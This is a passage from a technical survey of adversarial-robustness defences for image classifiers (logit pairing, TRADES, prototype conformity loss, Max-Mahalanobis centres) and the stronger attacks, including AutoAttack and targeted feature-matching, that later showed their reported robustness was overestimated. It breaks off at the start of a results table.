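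AutoAttack is also not the strongest general attack. Pan and colleagues let the perturbation exceed the budget for part of the search, which helps the attack avoid getting stuck, and then shrink it so that the final image always stays within the budget. This attack found more adversarial examples than AutoAttack on 95 of 105 robust networks and needed, on average, about 1/38 as many forward passes.

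More serious errors arise when the defence does not fit the assumptions behind AutoAttack. Pintor and colleagues found that the DLR loss can fail on a detector that gives unusual images almost equal scores for all classes, which makes the ratio's denominator extremely small. The detector's robust accuracy was 20% under APGD-DLR but only 2% under APGD-CE.

Dummy-class defences cause a larger error. For a task with K classes, the network has 2K outputs, so that each real class y has a dummy partner y + K. Training steers adversarial examples of class y towards the dummy, and the final step converts a dummy prediction back into the real class. A "cat" image that lands in the dummy class for cats therefore still gets the label "cat". AutoAttack tries to make any other output exceed z_y, and the dummy is usually the easiest one to raise. An attack that really changes the label has to achieve

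max(z_y, z_{y+K}) < the largest of all the other logits.

Yu, Feng and colleagues (2026) designed a loss for this condition in *Dummy-Aware Weighted Attack (DAWA)*. It is a weighted sum of two cross-entropies, one that pushes the image away from the real class and one that pushes it away from the dummy class. The weight on the real class is 1/(1 + exp(−c(z_y − z_{y+K}))), where the constant c controls how sharply the attack shifts its effort to whichever class currently has the larger logit. Before computing the loss, the attack divides all logits by the gap between the two largest, which prevents the vanishing gradients described earlier. For example, the logits 10, 6, 2 and 0 become 2.5, 1.5, 0.5 and 0, and multiplying them all by 100 first would give the same result.

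On CIFAR-10 with a perturbation budget of 8/255, adversarial training with dummy classes had 58.61% robust accuracy under AutoAttack, which used 4,900 steps. DAWA reduced this to 32.01% in 100 steps, and a 1,000-step version that also used targeted attacks reduced it to 29.52%. Across three such defences on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, AutoAttack overestimated robust accuracy by 10 to 29 percentage points. Using four different searches did not prevent this, because all four optimised for an outcome that the defence had made harmless.

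## Adversarial logit pairing (2018): matching the outputs for clean and attacked images

By early 2018, adversarial training worked on small images such as those in CIFAR-10, but nobody had made it work on ImageNet, a collection of more than a million photographs in 1,000 classes. Kannan, Kurakin and Goodfellow (2018) tried to do so in *Adversarial Logit Pairing* by adding a penalty, which became the first widely noticed consistency constraint.

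Ordinary adversarial training shows the network an attacked photograph of a cat together with the label "cat". Nothing in the training tells the network that this image is almost identical to one particular photograph. Adversarial logit pairing (ALP) adds that information by penalising any difference between the logits for an image and the logits for its attacked copy:

J + λ · (1/m) Σᵢ ‖f(xᵢ) − f(x̃ᵢ)‖², summed over the m images in a batch

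Here f(x) is the vector of logits, x̃ᵢ is the PGD-perturbed copy of xᵢ, and λ is the penalty weight. J is the usual classification loss, which Kannan and colleagues computed on an equal mixture of clean and attacked images. They hoped the penalty would make the logits depend on meaningful features, such as the position of a cat's ears. They also suggested pairing the features of intermediate layers in the same way.

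### Two variants without adversarial examples

To see how much the penalty achieved by itself, Kannan and colleagues also applied it to clean images alone. Clean logit pairing takes two random training images, usually from different classes, and penalises the difference between their logits. This seems to work against classification, since a cat and a truck need different logits. For independent random pairs, the average penalty is

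E‖f(x) − f(x′)‖² = 2 Σ Var(z_c), summed over all classes c,

so the network can reduce it by making all its logits vary less. Kannan and colleagues suspected that the benefit came from smaller logits, and tested this with logit squeezing, which drops the pairs and penalises the size of the logits directly. They combined both variants with Gaussian noise on the training images.

The results looked good for methods that add almost no computation to training. On MNIST, logit squeezing reached 86.4% robust accuracy under PGD, compared with 93.2% for adversarial training. On SVHN, a dataset of house-number photographs, clean logit pairing reached 39.1%, compared with 44.4% for adversarial training.

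### The ImageNet claim

The main claim concerned ImageNet, with an l∞ budget of 16/255. The attacks were white-box and targeted, used at most ten steps, and aimed at either a random class or the network's least likely class. Kannan and colleagues chose targeted attacks because ImageNet contains many similar classes, and confusing two breeds of dog is not a serious error. Under the most damaging of these attacks, an Inception-v3 network had 0.7% accuracy after ordinary training, 3.9% after adversarial training and 27.9% after ALP. With ALP, its accuracy on clean images was 72%.

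This was a lenient test. A defence that resists attacks towards a random class may still fail against attacks that accept any wrong class. Ten steps were also few for so large a budget. Each step was at most 2/255, so PGD could move a pixel value by at most 20/255. The permitted range was 32/255 wide, so PGD could not always reach the far side from a random starting point. Kannan and colleagues did warn that they had no proof of robustness and that later attacks might succeed.

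### A longer attack on the released network

Four months later, Engstrom, Ilyas and Athalye (2018), in *Evaluating and Understanding the Robustness of Adversarial Logit Pairing*, attacked a network that Kannan and colleagues had released with their code. They raised the number of PGD steps in the released evaluation code from 20 to 100, and accuracy fell considerably. They then wrote their own standard PGD attack and ran it until it converged or reached 1,000 steps.

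At the same budget of 16/255, the network classified 0.6% of images correctly under targeted attack, and the attack produced the chosen wrong class for 98.6%. Under untargeted attack, accuracy was 0.1%. An undefended network also had roughly 0% accuracy at this budget. The only protection ALP provided was that the attack needed more steps.

Kannan and colleagues acknowledged the result in private correspondence, but said the figures in their paper came from different, unreleased networks, which they were still investigating. Engstrom and colleagues attacked a ResNet-v2-50 for ImageNet images reduced to 64 × 64 pixels, according to their published code, *adversarial logit pairing analysis*. Their re-evaluation therefore refutes the released network's claimed robustness, but does not directly test the network behind the 27.9% figure.

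Other evidence suggests that the original paper's comparison was too favourable to ALP. In *Feature Denoising for Improving Adversarial Robustness*, Xie, Wu and colleagues (2018) trained a ResNet-101 on ImageNet with adversarial training but no pairing, using only attacked images and 30 attack steps per batch. Under ten steps of targeted PGD at the same budget, its accuracy was 49.7%, compared with 27.9% for ALP and the 3.9% that Kannan and colleagues had measured for adversarial training. The networks and code differed, so these figures do not isolate the effect of pairing, but they show that adversarial training could work on ImageNet without it.

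### How a network can satisfy the penalty without becoming robust

The penalty compares the logits for the clean image with those for only one other point, where the training attack stops. Training can make the two sets of logits agree by moving the decision boundary out of the attacker's reach, as intended, or by making the attack stop at a harmless point.

In a hypothetical example, the margin, which is the correct logit minus the largest wrong one, is 4 at the clean image. Along one direction away from the image, it rises to 5 at a distance of two brightness steps, then falls by 1 per step to −1 at eight steps, the edge of the budget. The network gives a wrong label beyond the seventh step, but an attack that starts within the first two steps follows the gradient back to the clean image. The clean and attacked images then have nearly the same logits, so the penalty is close to zero. Training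 therefore does little to remove the peak in the margin or correct the wrong label beyond it.

Engstrom and colleagues found signs of such ridges when they plotted the loss around test images. They varied each image along two directions, the sign of the gradient and a random pattern of pluses and minuses, and showed the loss as height. Around some images, the ALP network's loss was unusually low near the image and was bumpier than an undefended network's.

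Smaller logits also reduce the penalty. Suppose the logits are 10, 6, 2 and 0 for a clean image and 6, 10, 2 and 0 for its attacked copy, so the attack has changed the label. The squared distance is 32. Dividing all the network's logits by 10 reduces it to 0.32, but the attacked copy still gets the wrong label, so a small penalty is no evidence of robustness. The classification loss limits this shrinking, because the probability of the correct class for the clean image falls from 0.98 to 0.40. Shrinking the logits does not by itself hinder an l∞ attack.

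### Which variants kept some robustness

Engstrom and colleagues tested a single ALP network, whose classification loss used only clean images. They did not test the two variants that take little compute, or the combination with adversarial training that Kannan and colleagues mainly recommended. Mosbach, Andriushchenko and colleagues (2018) tested all of these on three datasets in *Logit Pairing Methods Can Fool Gradient-Based Attacks*. They searched for the attack's best step size and number of steps, then repeated the attack from many random starting points.

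The table gives robust accuracy at l∞ budgets of 0.3 for MNIST and 16/255 for CIFAR-10, twice the usual CIFAR-10 budget. The default attack is one run of PGD with 40 steps on MNIST and 10 on CIFAR-10. The strongest attack uses larger steps and more of them, with 200 steps from each of 10,000 starting points on MNIST and 400 steps from each of 100 starting points on CIFAR-10.

| Training | MNIST, default | MNIST, strongest | CIFAR-10, default | CIFAR-10, strongest |
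|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean logit pairing | 62.4% | 4.1% | 2.8% | 0.0% |
| Logit squeezing | 70.6% | 5.0% | 27.0% | 1.7% |
| ALP, classification loss on clean images only | 96.0% | 88.9% | 23.6% | 10.7% |
| Adversarial training, half the images attacked | 95.6% | 88.2% | 18.6% | 7.3% |
| The same with ALP | 97.2% | 89.9% | 21.8% | 10.5% |
| Adversarial training, all images attacked | 95.2% | 88.0% | 16.0% | 6.7% |
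| The same with ALP | 96.6% | 85.7% | 19.0% | 6.4% |

Clean logit pairing and logit squeezing gave almost no protection. Logit squeezing had the highest score of all under the default attack on CIFAR-10, but its score fell close to zero under the strongest attack. The standard comparison of white-box and black-box attacks would have raised suspicion. On MNIST, a black-box attack that estimates gradients from the network's outputs reduced the accuracy of the network trained with logit squeezing to 54.1%, compared with 70.6% under the default white-box PGD attack.

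Repeated starts matter because PGD may succeed from very few starting points when the loss surface is distorted. If one start in a thousand works for an image, a single run will almost certainly miss the adversarial example that 10,000 runs would almost certainly find. Mosbach and colleagues plotted the final loss of 10,000 runs on individual MNIST images and found some images for which only a good starting point led to a high loss.

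ALP did better than the variants that need less computation, since it trains on real adversarial examples even when they enter only through the penalty. Its advantage over adversarial training was small and inconsistent. It added about three points on CIFAR-10 when half the training images were attacked, but nothing when all of them were. Each figure comes from 1,000 test images, so a difference of one or two points may be due to chance. Mosbach and colleagues also left open whether the remaining gain was real robustness or further distortion of the loss surface. A bumpy surface does not settle the question, because the ALP network in the third row had a local maximum of the loss at the plotted test images and still withstood their strongest attack on MNIST.

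On Tiny ImageNet, a smaller version of ImageNet with 200 classes, they attacked another network that Kannan and colleagues had released. Its accuracy fell from 31.8% under the default attack to 3.6% under the strongest. For networks trained only on attacked images, adding ALP raised robust accuracy from 16.3% to 16.5% and lowered clean accuracy from 41.2% to 37.0%.

Research on logit penalties continued after these results. Shafahi, Ghiasi and colleagues (2019), in *Label Smoothing and Logit Squeezing*, reported that combining such penalties with Gaussian noise often gave more robustness than adversarial training, without using any adversarial examples. Mosbach and colleagues had already broken networks trained with logit squeezing and noise, so such a claim needs testing against a very strong attack. *Improved Adversarial Robustness via Logit Regularization Methods* (2019) separates the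 effect of pairing logits from that of restraining them, and adds both to adversarial training. It reports better results on CIFAR-10 than earlier defences against PGD-based attacks, which had previously made logit pairing look more robust than it was.

### TRADES: an attack on the penalty itself

A similar penalty held up much better in TRADES, a training method that Zhang, Xing and colleagues (2019), in *Theoretically Principled Trade-off between Robustness and Accuracy*, derived by splitting a classifier's errors under attack into two parts. The first consists of clean images that the classifier already gets wrong. The second consists of images that it gets right but that lie within the budget of a decision boundary. TRADES has one term for each part:

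min over θ of E[ L(f(x), y) + β · max over δ within the budget of KL(f(x), f(x + δ)) ]

L is the cross-entropy on the clean image. KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how much the two sets of class probabilities differ. The constant β sets the balance between clean and robust accuracy.

ALP and TRADES are similar but choose the attacked image differently. In ALP, the training attack tries to change the classification (on ImageNet, towards a chosen class), and the penalty then measures the difference between the clean and attacked logits. In TRADES, the attack searches within the budget for the image whose output diverges most from the clean output, so it maximises the same divergence that training then reduces. The search starts from a tiny random shift because the divergence and its gradient are both zero at the clean image.

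For two classes, Zhang and colleagues prove that their penalty limits the second kind of error. The network has a single score f(x), whose sign gives the class, and the penalty is φ(f(x) · f(x′)/λ), where φ can be the hinge function φ(a) = max(1 − a, 0). If an attacked image x′ gets a different label from x, the product of the scores is negative and the penalty is greater than 1. Shrinking the scores towards zero brings the penalty close to 1, but no lower. With ALP's squared distance, scores of 0.01 and −0.01 would give a penalty of only 0.0004 despite the changed label.

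This guarantee assumes that the attack finds the true maximum, which PGD may not do. The multi-class version also doesn't protect against shrinking, because the KL divergence between two nearly uniform probability distributions is close to zero. The evidence for ordinary image classifiers therefore comes from experiments.

Zhang and colleagues trained a large CIFAR-10 network with β = 6 and a perturbation budget of 0.031, almost exactly 8/255. The network had 84.92% accuracy on clean images and 56.61% under 20 steps of PGD. Extending the attack to 1,000 steps made almost no difference, lowering accuracy to 56.43%. Croce and Hein later measured 53.08% with AutoAttack, about three points below the published figure and nine points above their result for the adversarially trained network of Mądry and colleagues. The gradient-free Square Attack was the weakest of AutoAttack's four attacks, leaving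 accuracy at 59.43%, as expected when the gradients are useful.

TRADES can still fail in the same way as logit pairing under other settings. In *Adversarial Robustness Overestimation and Instability in TRADES*, Li, Liang and colleagues (2024) trained ResNet-18 networks on CIFAR-100 with β = 3 and reported two runs that differed only in random seed. The first had 28.7% robust accuracy under ten steps of PGD but only 10.4% under AutoAttack. The second had 24.4% and 20.3%, so testing with PGD alone would have made the less robust network look better.

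Li and colleagues counted a run as unstable if its accuracy under PGD was at least eight points higher than under Square Attack. With their default batch size and learning rate, this happened on CIFAR-100 in all ten runs at β = 1, seven of ten at β = 3 and none at β = 6. On CIFAR-10 it happened in one of six runs at β = 1 and in none at the higher values. Smaller batches and higher learning rates made instability more common. When they halved the batch size, one run in ten was unstable even at β = 6.

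During one unstable run, accuracy on the attacked training images briefly rose above accuracy on the clean ones, so the training attack was making images easier to classify. At the same time, the gradient of the KL term spiked while that of the classification term stayed steady. Li and colleagues concluded that the network had overfitted to its own training attack by making the loss surface hard to search. Some runs recovered on their own. For the others, adding Gaussian noise to ten batches whenever the attack stopped converging properly reduced the average gap between accuracy under PGD and under AutoAttack from 14.7 points to 4.5. The gap in a stable run was about the same.

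## Prototype conformity loss (2019): separating the classes inside the hidden layers

Logit pairing and TRADES constrain a network's outputs, whereas Mustafa, Khan and colleagues constrained its hidden layers in *Adversarial Defense by Restricting the Hidden Space of Deep Neural Networks* (2019). They argued that small perturbations can change an image's predicted label because images of different classes lie close together in feature space. Their defence, the prototype conformity loss, gives each class a centre in feature space and trains the network to place images near their own class's centre and far from the others. Some later comparison tables, including those in the 2024 paper on the Feature Pattern Consistency Constraint, call this defence RHS.

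### The loss and where it applies

For an image of class y with features f, the loss is

PC(f, y) = ‖f − c_y‖ − (1/(k − 1)) Σ ( ‖f − c_j‖ + ‖c_y − c_j‖ ), summed over all classes j other than y

Here k is the number of classes and c_j is the centre of class j. Training adjusts the centres together with the network's weights, unlike a 2020 defence that fixes them in advance. The term ‖f − c_y‖ pulls the image towards the centre of its own class. The distances ‖f − c_j‖ have a minus sign, so the loss falls as the image moves away from the other centres. The terms ‖c_y − c_j‖ push the centres apart. Dividing by k − 1 turns the sum into an average, so that the wrong classes don't outweigh the correct one.

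Suppose two classes have centres 8 apart. An image 1 away from its own centre, directly towards the other centre, has a loss of 1 − (7 + 8) = −14. At its own centre, its loss would be 0 − (8 + 8) = −16.

For CIFAR-10, Mustafa and colleagues used a ResNet-110, whose convolutional layers form three groups. They applied the loss after the second group, after the third group, and at a fully connected layer just before the class scores. After the second group, an auxiliary branch averages each feature map and passes the averages through a small layer, which produces 512 numbers for the loss. After the third group, the branch only averages the maps. They trained the network for 200 passes through the data with cross-entropy alone, then for 300 with the sum of cross-entropy and the three prototype losses. At test time, the network predicts from its ordinary class scores.

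### Why a wider gap need not help

Mustafa and colleagues support the loss with a geometric argument. An attacker with a given budget can move an image's features by at most some distance λ. If the features of images from different classes are always more than 2λ apart, the regions the attacker can reach from each class cannot overlap, and a suitable decision boundary between them would withstand every attack within the budget.

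This is correct, but the condition involves both the gap and λ, and the loss acts directly only on the gap. How large λ is depends on how strongly the network stretches small image changes. If a change of length r moves the features by at most K · r, an attacker who has to cross half of a gap D needs a change of at least

r = D / (2K)

Suppose the gap is 8 and the stretch K is 20. The attacker has to move the features by 4, which takes an image change of 4/20 = 0.2, well within the usual l2 budget of 0.5. If training doubles the gap to 16 but also doubles the stretch to 40, the features have to move by 8, and the necessary image change is still 8/40 = 0.2. With a gap of 16, the argument guarantees protection against the full budget only if the stretch stays below 16.

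A network can easily produce this useless separation by doubling the weights and biases of the layer that computes the features and halving the weights of the classifier that follows. Every image then gets the same logits as before, so the network is no more robust. But if the centres move with the features, every distance in the loss doubles. In the two-class example, the loss for an image at its own centre falls from −16 to −32. The loss has no lower limit, so training can always reduce it further by scaling up the features and centres.

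In a longer follow-up, Mustafa, Khan and colleagues (2020), in *Deeply Supervised Discriminative Learning for Adversarial Defense*, replaced the distances with squared distances. This has a side effect that they do not discuss. The gradient of the squared loss with respect to an image's features is

2 · (average of the other centres − c_y)

Because the features f cancel out, the loss pushes every image of a class in the same direction by the same amount, even if the image is already at or beyond the class centre. The loss still separates the classes, but it no longer draws images of the same class together, so any such clustering has to come from the cross-entropy or from the way the layers interact.

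The defence could still work, since training might widen the gap faster than it increases the stretch. The follow-up plots the class clusters moving apart during training, and a caption calls the result "guaranteed robustness". The plots are evidence of a growing gap, but the guarantee also requires a limit on λ. Parseval networks, an earlier defence that Mustafa and colleagues cite, limit the stretch of each layer. Adversarial training can also limit it to some extent, because the loss then pulls the features of attacked images towards the correct centre, but only for the perturbations that the training attack finds.

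### The original experiments

Mustafa and colleagues tested the ResNet-110 on CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and SVHN, and a six-layer CNN on MNIST and Fashion-MNIST, a similar set of clothing images. They attacked the networks with FGSM, PGD, two close variants of PGD, and an l2 attack with 1,000 steps. For adversarial training, they mixed clean images with attacked ones, drawing the budget at random between 0.01 and 0.05 on CIFAR-10. The table gives their CIFAR-10 results at an l∞ budget of 0.03, slightly below 8/255. The last column covers a transfer attack from an undefended VGG-19.

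| Training | Clean | FGSM | PGD | PGD transferred from VGG-19 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cross-entropy only | 90.80% | 21.4% | 0.01% | 29.1% |
| Prototype loss | 90.45% | 67.7% | 27.2% | 76.4% |
| Prototype loss and FGSM training | 91.28% | 75.8% | 42.5% | 84.5% |
| Prototype loss and PGD training | 91.89% | 74.9% | 46.7% | 88.8% |

Without adversarial training, accuracy under PGD rose from 13.56% with the loss at the last hidden layer alone to 20.70% with it at the last two positions and 27.23% with it at all three. Applying the loss only to the first layer gave no protection and reduced clean accuracy to 74.30%.

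PGD took only ten steps, which is few whichever step size was used. According to the 2019 paper, each step was a tenth of the budget, so some runs could not reach the far side of the permitted range, as in the ImageNet test of logit pairing. The 2020 follow-up reports the same accuracies but gives the step size as a quarter of the budget, which would remove this restriction.

Mustafa and colleagues also ran what they called an adaptive attack, which raised the cross-entropy and the prototype loss together. It lowered accuracy only from 27.2% to 27.09% for the network without adversarial training, and from 46.7% to 44.75% for the one trained with PGD. This attack makes poor use of the centres, because raising the prototype loss pushes the features away from the correct centre and towards the nine wrong centres on average, while the attacker needs to reach only one. Feature matching, or a separate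 attack on each wrong centre, would have been a more direct test.

Attacks can also exploit the hidden layers directly, so supervising those layers during training does not by itself make them safe. *LAFEAT*, which introduced a later attack of this kind, found that latent features made gradient-based attacks converge faster.

Even on the original figures, the claim to outperform all earlier defences was too broad. On CIFAR-10 at a budget of 0.02, the prototype loss alone had 39.3% accuracy under PGD, lower than the 48.5% for Mądry and colleagues' adversarially trained network. Combining the prototype loss with PGD training gave 58.5%. The 2019 comparison on MNIST left out Mądry and colleagues' network. When Mustafa and colleagues added it in 2020, it had 93.7% accuracy at a budget of 0.15, compared with 80.2% for their best network.

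The follow-up also applied other distance-based losses at the same depths. One was a triplet loss, which trains the network to place each image closer to an image of its own class than to one of another class. On CIFAR-10 it came close to the prototype loss, with 25.5% accuracy under PGD. On CIFAR-100 it reached only 9.1%, compared with 25.9% for the prototype loss. These comparisons used the same short attacks, so they may reflect how well each loss hinders PGD more than how robust it makes the network.

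### From 32% to 0.28%

Croce and Hein tested a publicly available ResNet-110 trained with this defence in their AutoAttack study. It classified 89.16% of clean CIFAR-10 images correctly. They list its previously reported robust accuracy at a budget of 8/255 as 32.32%, but they measured 0.28%, or 28 of the 10,000 test images.

| Attack | Accuracy left |
|---|---|
| Previously reported | 32.32% |
| PGD, steps of a tenth of the budget | 17.04% |
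| PGD, steps of a quarter of the budget | 13.79% |
| PGD, steps of twice the budget | 4.39% |
| APGD-CE | 8.16% |
| Targeted APGD-DLR | 1.13% |
| Targeted FAB | 0.71% |
| Square Attack (black-box) | 33.91% |
| All four parts of AutoAttack together | 0.28% |

Plain PGD, with more steps, more starting points and a larger step size, removed most of the apparent robustness. No attack here uses the class centres or the auxiliary branches. The attacker could change the label of almost every image within the perturbation budget, even though the classes may well have been far apart in feature space.

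The step sizes suggest why the original evaluation failed. For most networks in the study, PGD was weaker with steps of twice the budget than with smaller steps. On Mądry and colleagues' network, for example, the large steps left 46.46% accuracy, while steps of a quarter of the budget left 44.83%. On the prototype-loss network, the large steps worked far better than small ones. Croce and Hein think that defences with this pattern have a loss surface unsuited to ordinary gradient search, so that PGD with huge steps succeeds by acting as an informed random search.

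Large logits do not seem to be the main cause, because the DLR loss, which is unaffected by the scale of the logits, did not help PGD. With the smallest steps, PGD left 22.16% accuracy with the DLR loss and 17.04% with cross-entropy. Choosing a target class did help. APGD on the untargeted DLR loss left 4.54% accuracy, and trying nine target classes separately reduced this to 1.13%.

The tested network was probably trained without adversarial examples. The 32.32% figure appears in neither paper by Mustafa and colleagues. The closest match is on their code page, which lists 89.55% clean accuracy and 31.10% under PGD for a network with the prototype loss, and lists the adversarial training scripts separately. The 0.28% result therefore refutes the claim that the loss alone gives substantial robustness, but does not directly test the 46.7% reported for the loss combined with PGD training.

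There is also reason to doubt the higher figure. It came with 91.89% clean accuracy, and none of the CIFAR-10 networks that Croce and Hein tested at 8/255 combined more than 90% clean accuracy with more than 37% robust accuracy. RobustBench now lists networks with about 93% clean and 71% robust accuracy, but they train on 50 million additional synthetic images, which Mustafa and colleagues did not use.

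### A broken network that passes the sanity check

Mustafa and colleagues checked for gradient masking. They reported that attacks with many steps were more effective than FGSM, that larger perturbations lowered accuracy, eventually to zero, and that white-box attacks were more effective than black-box ones. From the last comparison, they concluded that their defence "does not obfuscate gradients".

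Croce and Hein's results show how little that comparison can establish. On the network they tested, the white-box APGD-CE attack left 8.16% accuracy and the black-box Square Attack left 33.91%. The network therefore passed the check, because the white-box attack lowered accuracy more. Even the reported white-box figure of 32.32% would have passed, by less than two points. Yet the true robust accuracy was at most 0.28%. The check missed this because it only compares the attacks with each other, and both overestimated the network's robustness.

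A weak black-box attack makes the check even easier to pass. Mustafa and colleagues used perturbations transferred from other networks, mainly the undefended VGG-19. Their PGD-trained network kept 88.80% accuracy against the VGG-19 perturbations and 71.72% against perturbations from Mądry and colleagues' network, so the choice of substitute alone changed the result by 17 points. Checking whether PGD had converged would have been more useful here, since accuracy fell considerably when Croce and Hein gave it more steps and restarts.

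Neither the code page nor the 2020 follow-up addresses the AutoAttack result. The follow-up repeats the original CIFAR-10 figures and the argument about masking, but it may have been written before the AutoAttack study, which came out the same year.

Salman Khan, a co-author of the defence, later co-wrote *Guidance Through Surrogate* (Naseer et al., 2022), which studied other defences that generally pass the tests of Athalye and colleagues but lose much of their accuracy under a stronger attack. To build a masked network on purpose, Naseer and colleagues trained a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 with single-step attacks that began from a large random shift. It had 0% accuracy under 20 steps of PGD, but adding strong label smoothing, which lowers the target probability of the correct class below one, raised this to about 75%. They attribute the increase to a loss surface that is smooth only near the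 training images. To get past it, their attack takes its direction partly from a second network whose gradients are still useful.

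## Fixed class centres (2020): the Max-Mahalanobis loss and the attack aimed at its centres

The prototype conformity loss lets the class centres move during training, so a network can lower the loss just by scaling up the features and centres together. *Rethinking Softmax Cross-Entropy Loss for Adversarial Robustness* (Pang, Xu and colleagues, 2019) prevents this by fixing the centres before training starts. Its Max-Mahalanobis centre loss (MMC), presented at ICLR 2020, replaces cross-entropy.

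### Placing the centres

MMC gives each of the L classes a centre μᵢ in the feature space of the last hidden layer. The centres all have the same length, 10 in the main experiments, and point in directions that maximise the smallest angle between any two. Two centres lie at opposite ends of a line segment, three form an equilateral triangle, and four form a regular tetrahedron.

A short calculation gives the limit for any number of classes. If the centres have length 1, then

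0 ≤ ‖Σ μᵢ‖² = L + Σ μᵢ · μⱼ, with the last sum over all ordered pairs i ≠ j.

There are L(L − 1) such pairs, so the average cosine between two centres is at least −1/(L − 1), and the largest cosine cannot be below the average. The best arrangement therefore gives every pair a cosine of exactly −1/(L − 1). This arrangement is a regular simplex, which fits into any feature space with at least L − 1 dimensions. For the ten classes of CIFAR-10, the cosine is −1/9 and the angle is about 96 degrees. With centres of length 10, any two are √(2 · 10² · (1 + 1/9)) ≈ 14.9 apart.

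### The loss and the argument from density

For an image of class y with features z, the loss is

MMC(z, y) = ½ ‖z − μ_y‖²

At test time, the network predicts the class with the nearest centre. Because all the centres have the same length, this is also the class with the largest dot product z · μᵢ, so the last step is a linear classifier with fixed weights. An earlier method, the center loss, pulls features towards centres that move during training. Used alone, it allows all the features and centres to shrink to zero, so it must be combined with the cross-entropy loss. Fixed centres prevent both this collapse and the unlimited growth that the prototype loss allows.

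Pang and colleagues justify MMC in terms of sample density, the number of training images per unit of volume in feature space. Earlier theoretical work had shown that robust learning can require many more examples than ordinary learning. Instead of collecting more images, they wanted to pack the features of the existing ones more closely, so that each image would have many neighbours of its own class.

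Cross-entropy does not encourage this, because the softmax depends only on the differences between logits. The loss can keep falling while the features move outwards and spread. Under MMC, an image with loss C lies at a distance of √(2C) from its centre, so a lower loss always means a smaller region. In 64 dimensions, halving the radius of a ball divides its volume by 2⁶⁴. Pang and colleagues also argue that cross-entropy effectively groups images by the pair formed by their correct class and their strongest wrong class. ImageNet would then have fewer than two images per group on average, compared with about 1,300 per class under MMC.

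The idea that denser features make a network more robust is only an intuition. Density describes where the network puts the training images and does not limit where it puts an image that an attacker has changed. In the formula r = D/(2K) from the discussion of the prototype loss, MMC fixes the gap D at 14.9 but does not limit the stretch K.

### The reported robustness

Pang and colleagues adapted PGD to their defence by attacking the MMC loss instead of cross-entropy. The untargeted version increases the distance from the correct centre, and the targeted version reduces the distance to the centre of a chosen wrong class. The table gives their results for a ResNet-32 on CIFAR-10 with 50 attack steps and a perturbation budget of 8/255.

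| Training | Clean | Targeted PGD | Untargeted PGD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cross-entropy | 92.9% | at most 1% | 3.6% |
| Same fixed centres, but with a softmax | 92.4% | at most 1% | 9.7% |
| MMC with randomly placed centres | 92.3% | 20.9% | 18.4% |
| MMC | 92.7% | 26.6% | 24.8% |
| Adversarial training with cross-entropy | 80.9% | 69.4% | 53.9% |
| Adversarial training with MMC | 81.8% | 70.1% | 55.0% |

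Even randomly placed centres raised accuracy under untargeted PGD from 3.6% to 18.4%, so most of the apparent gain came from pulling each class towards a fixed point. A deeper network, ResNet-110, reached 31.4% with MMC. Adversarial training gave higher accuracy under attack, but MMC took little more computation than ordinary training and hardly reduced clean accuracy.

The evaluation also passed several of the usual checks for gradient masking. Accuracy did not fall further with 100 or 200 attack steps. A black-box attack that estimates gradients from the network's outputs left 57.0% accuracy with 128 samples per estimate and 37.0% with 8,192. It approached the white-box attack's result but remained weaker.

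One result in the same paper should have raised doubts. An l2 attack that looks for the smallest harmful perturbation fooled the MMC network with an average perturbation length of 0.17, compared with 0.07 for cross-entropy and 0.68 for adversarial training. That average means at most about a third of the perturbations can be longer than 0.5, the usual l2 budget, so the attack must have succeeded within the budget on at least about two thirds of the images. An image that starts at its own class centre has to move 7.45 in feature space, half the gap between centres, to change its label. If an image change of 0.17 is enough to do this, the network amplifies that change roughly 44 times.

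### Three attempts at an attack

Tramèr and colleagues chose MMC as one of their thirteen case studies to represent defences that replace the cross-entropy loss in training. They expected attacks using cross-entropy to work badly on the loss surface of such a network, so they first looked at the logits. For MMC, the logit of a class is the negative distance to its centre. The largest logit was usually near 0 and the others near −200.

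The geometry of the centres explains these numbers if the distances are squared. An image exactly at its own centre has a squared distance of 0 to that centre and about 222 to each of the other nine. The softmax then gives every wrong class a probability of about e⁻²²², which the computer rounds to zero, so the cross-entropy gradient vanishes. This is an unintended effect of placing the centres 14.9 apart.

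Tramèr and colleagues recognised the pattern from defensive distillation, which Carlini, one of the team, had broken with Wagner in 2016 by dividing the logits by a large constant. They did the same here, but accuracy under attack fell only from 24% to 18%. Rescaling the logits doesn't change any prediction, so even this small drop showed that the original attack was not working properly.

They do not explain why rescaling helped so little, but the gradient suggests a reason. If the logits are −‖z − μᵢ‖²/T, where T is the constant, the gradient of the cross-entropy with respect to the features is

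(2/T) · (Σ pᵢ μᵢ − μ_y), summed over all classes i.

When T is very large, all ten probabilities pᵢ are nearly equal, and because the ten centres add up to zero, only −μ_y remains. The attack then pushes the features towards the average of the nine wrong centres, and they must move a distance of 10 before the label changes. Pushing them straight towards a single wrong centre changes the label after a distance of 7.45.

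In their final attempt, Tramèr and colleagues ignored the training procedure and considered only how the network chooses a label. It compares the features g(x) with ten known points and picks the nearest, so the attacker can aim for each of the nine wrong points in turn by minimising

‖g(x + δ) − μᵢ‖²

This attack reduced accuracy to below 0.5% at a budget of 0.031. It is a form of feature matching, but the attacker doesn't need an image of the other class because the defence specifies the features to imitate.

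### Why the original adaptive attack missed this

Tramèr and colleagues are not quite right to say that Pang and colleagues had not analysed adaptive attacks, because the targeted PGD in the original paper minimises the same distance to a wrong centre. That attack still left 26.6% accuracy. One likely difference is the number of targets. Pang and colleagues describe an attack on one target class, whereas Tramèr and colleagues tried all nine. If each attempt failed on 26.6% of images, independently of the others, all nine would fail on fewer than one image in 100,000. Attempts on the same image are not independent, but the calculation shows how much testing a single target can overestimate robustness.

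The untargeted version had a different fault. A larger distance from the correct centre doesn't always mean a stronger attack. Suppose an image's features start at the correct centre and the attack moves them a distance of 10 directly away from the origin. The MMC loss rises to 50, but the correct centre is still by far the nearest. Moving them 7.5 towards a wrong centre instead changes the label but raises the loss to only 28, so an attacker who maximises this loss would choose the first move, even though it leaves the label unchanged.

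Pang and colleagues had a better objective available. In their appendix, they describe a loss that combines the distance to the nearest wrong centre with the distance from the correct one, and they recommend it for causing misclassification. They used it in the l2 attack that found the short perturbations, but not in the PGD attack that produced their main results.

*Understanding Square Loss in Training Overparametrized Neural Network Classifiers* (2021) studies networks that are also trained with a squared loss towards equally spaced points, one for each class. The class probabilities estimated from these networks can fall below 0 or above 1, which causes a related problem for attacks designed for softmax probabilities.

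### The same result without knowledge of the centres

Croce and Hein ran AutoAttack at a budget of 8/255 on two published MMC networks, a ResNet-110 without adversarial training and a ResNet-32 with it.

| | MMC | MMC with adversarial training |
|---|---|---|
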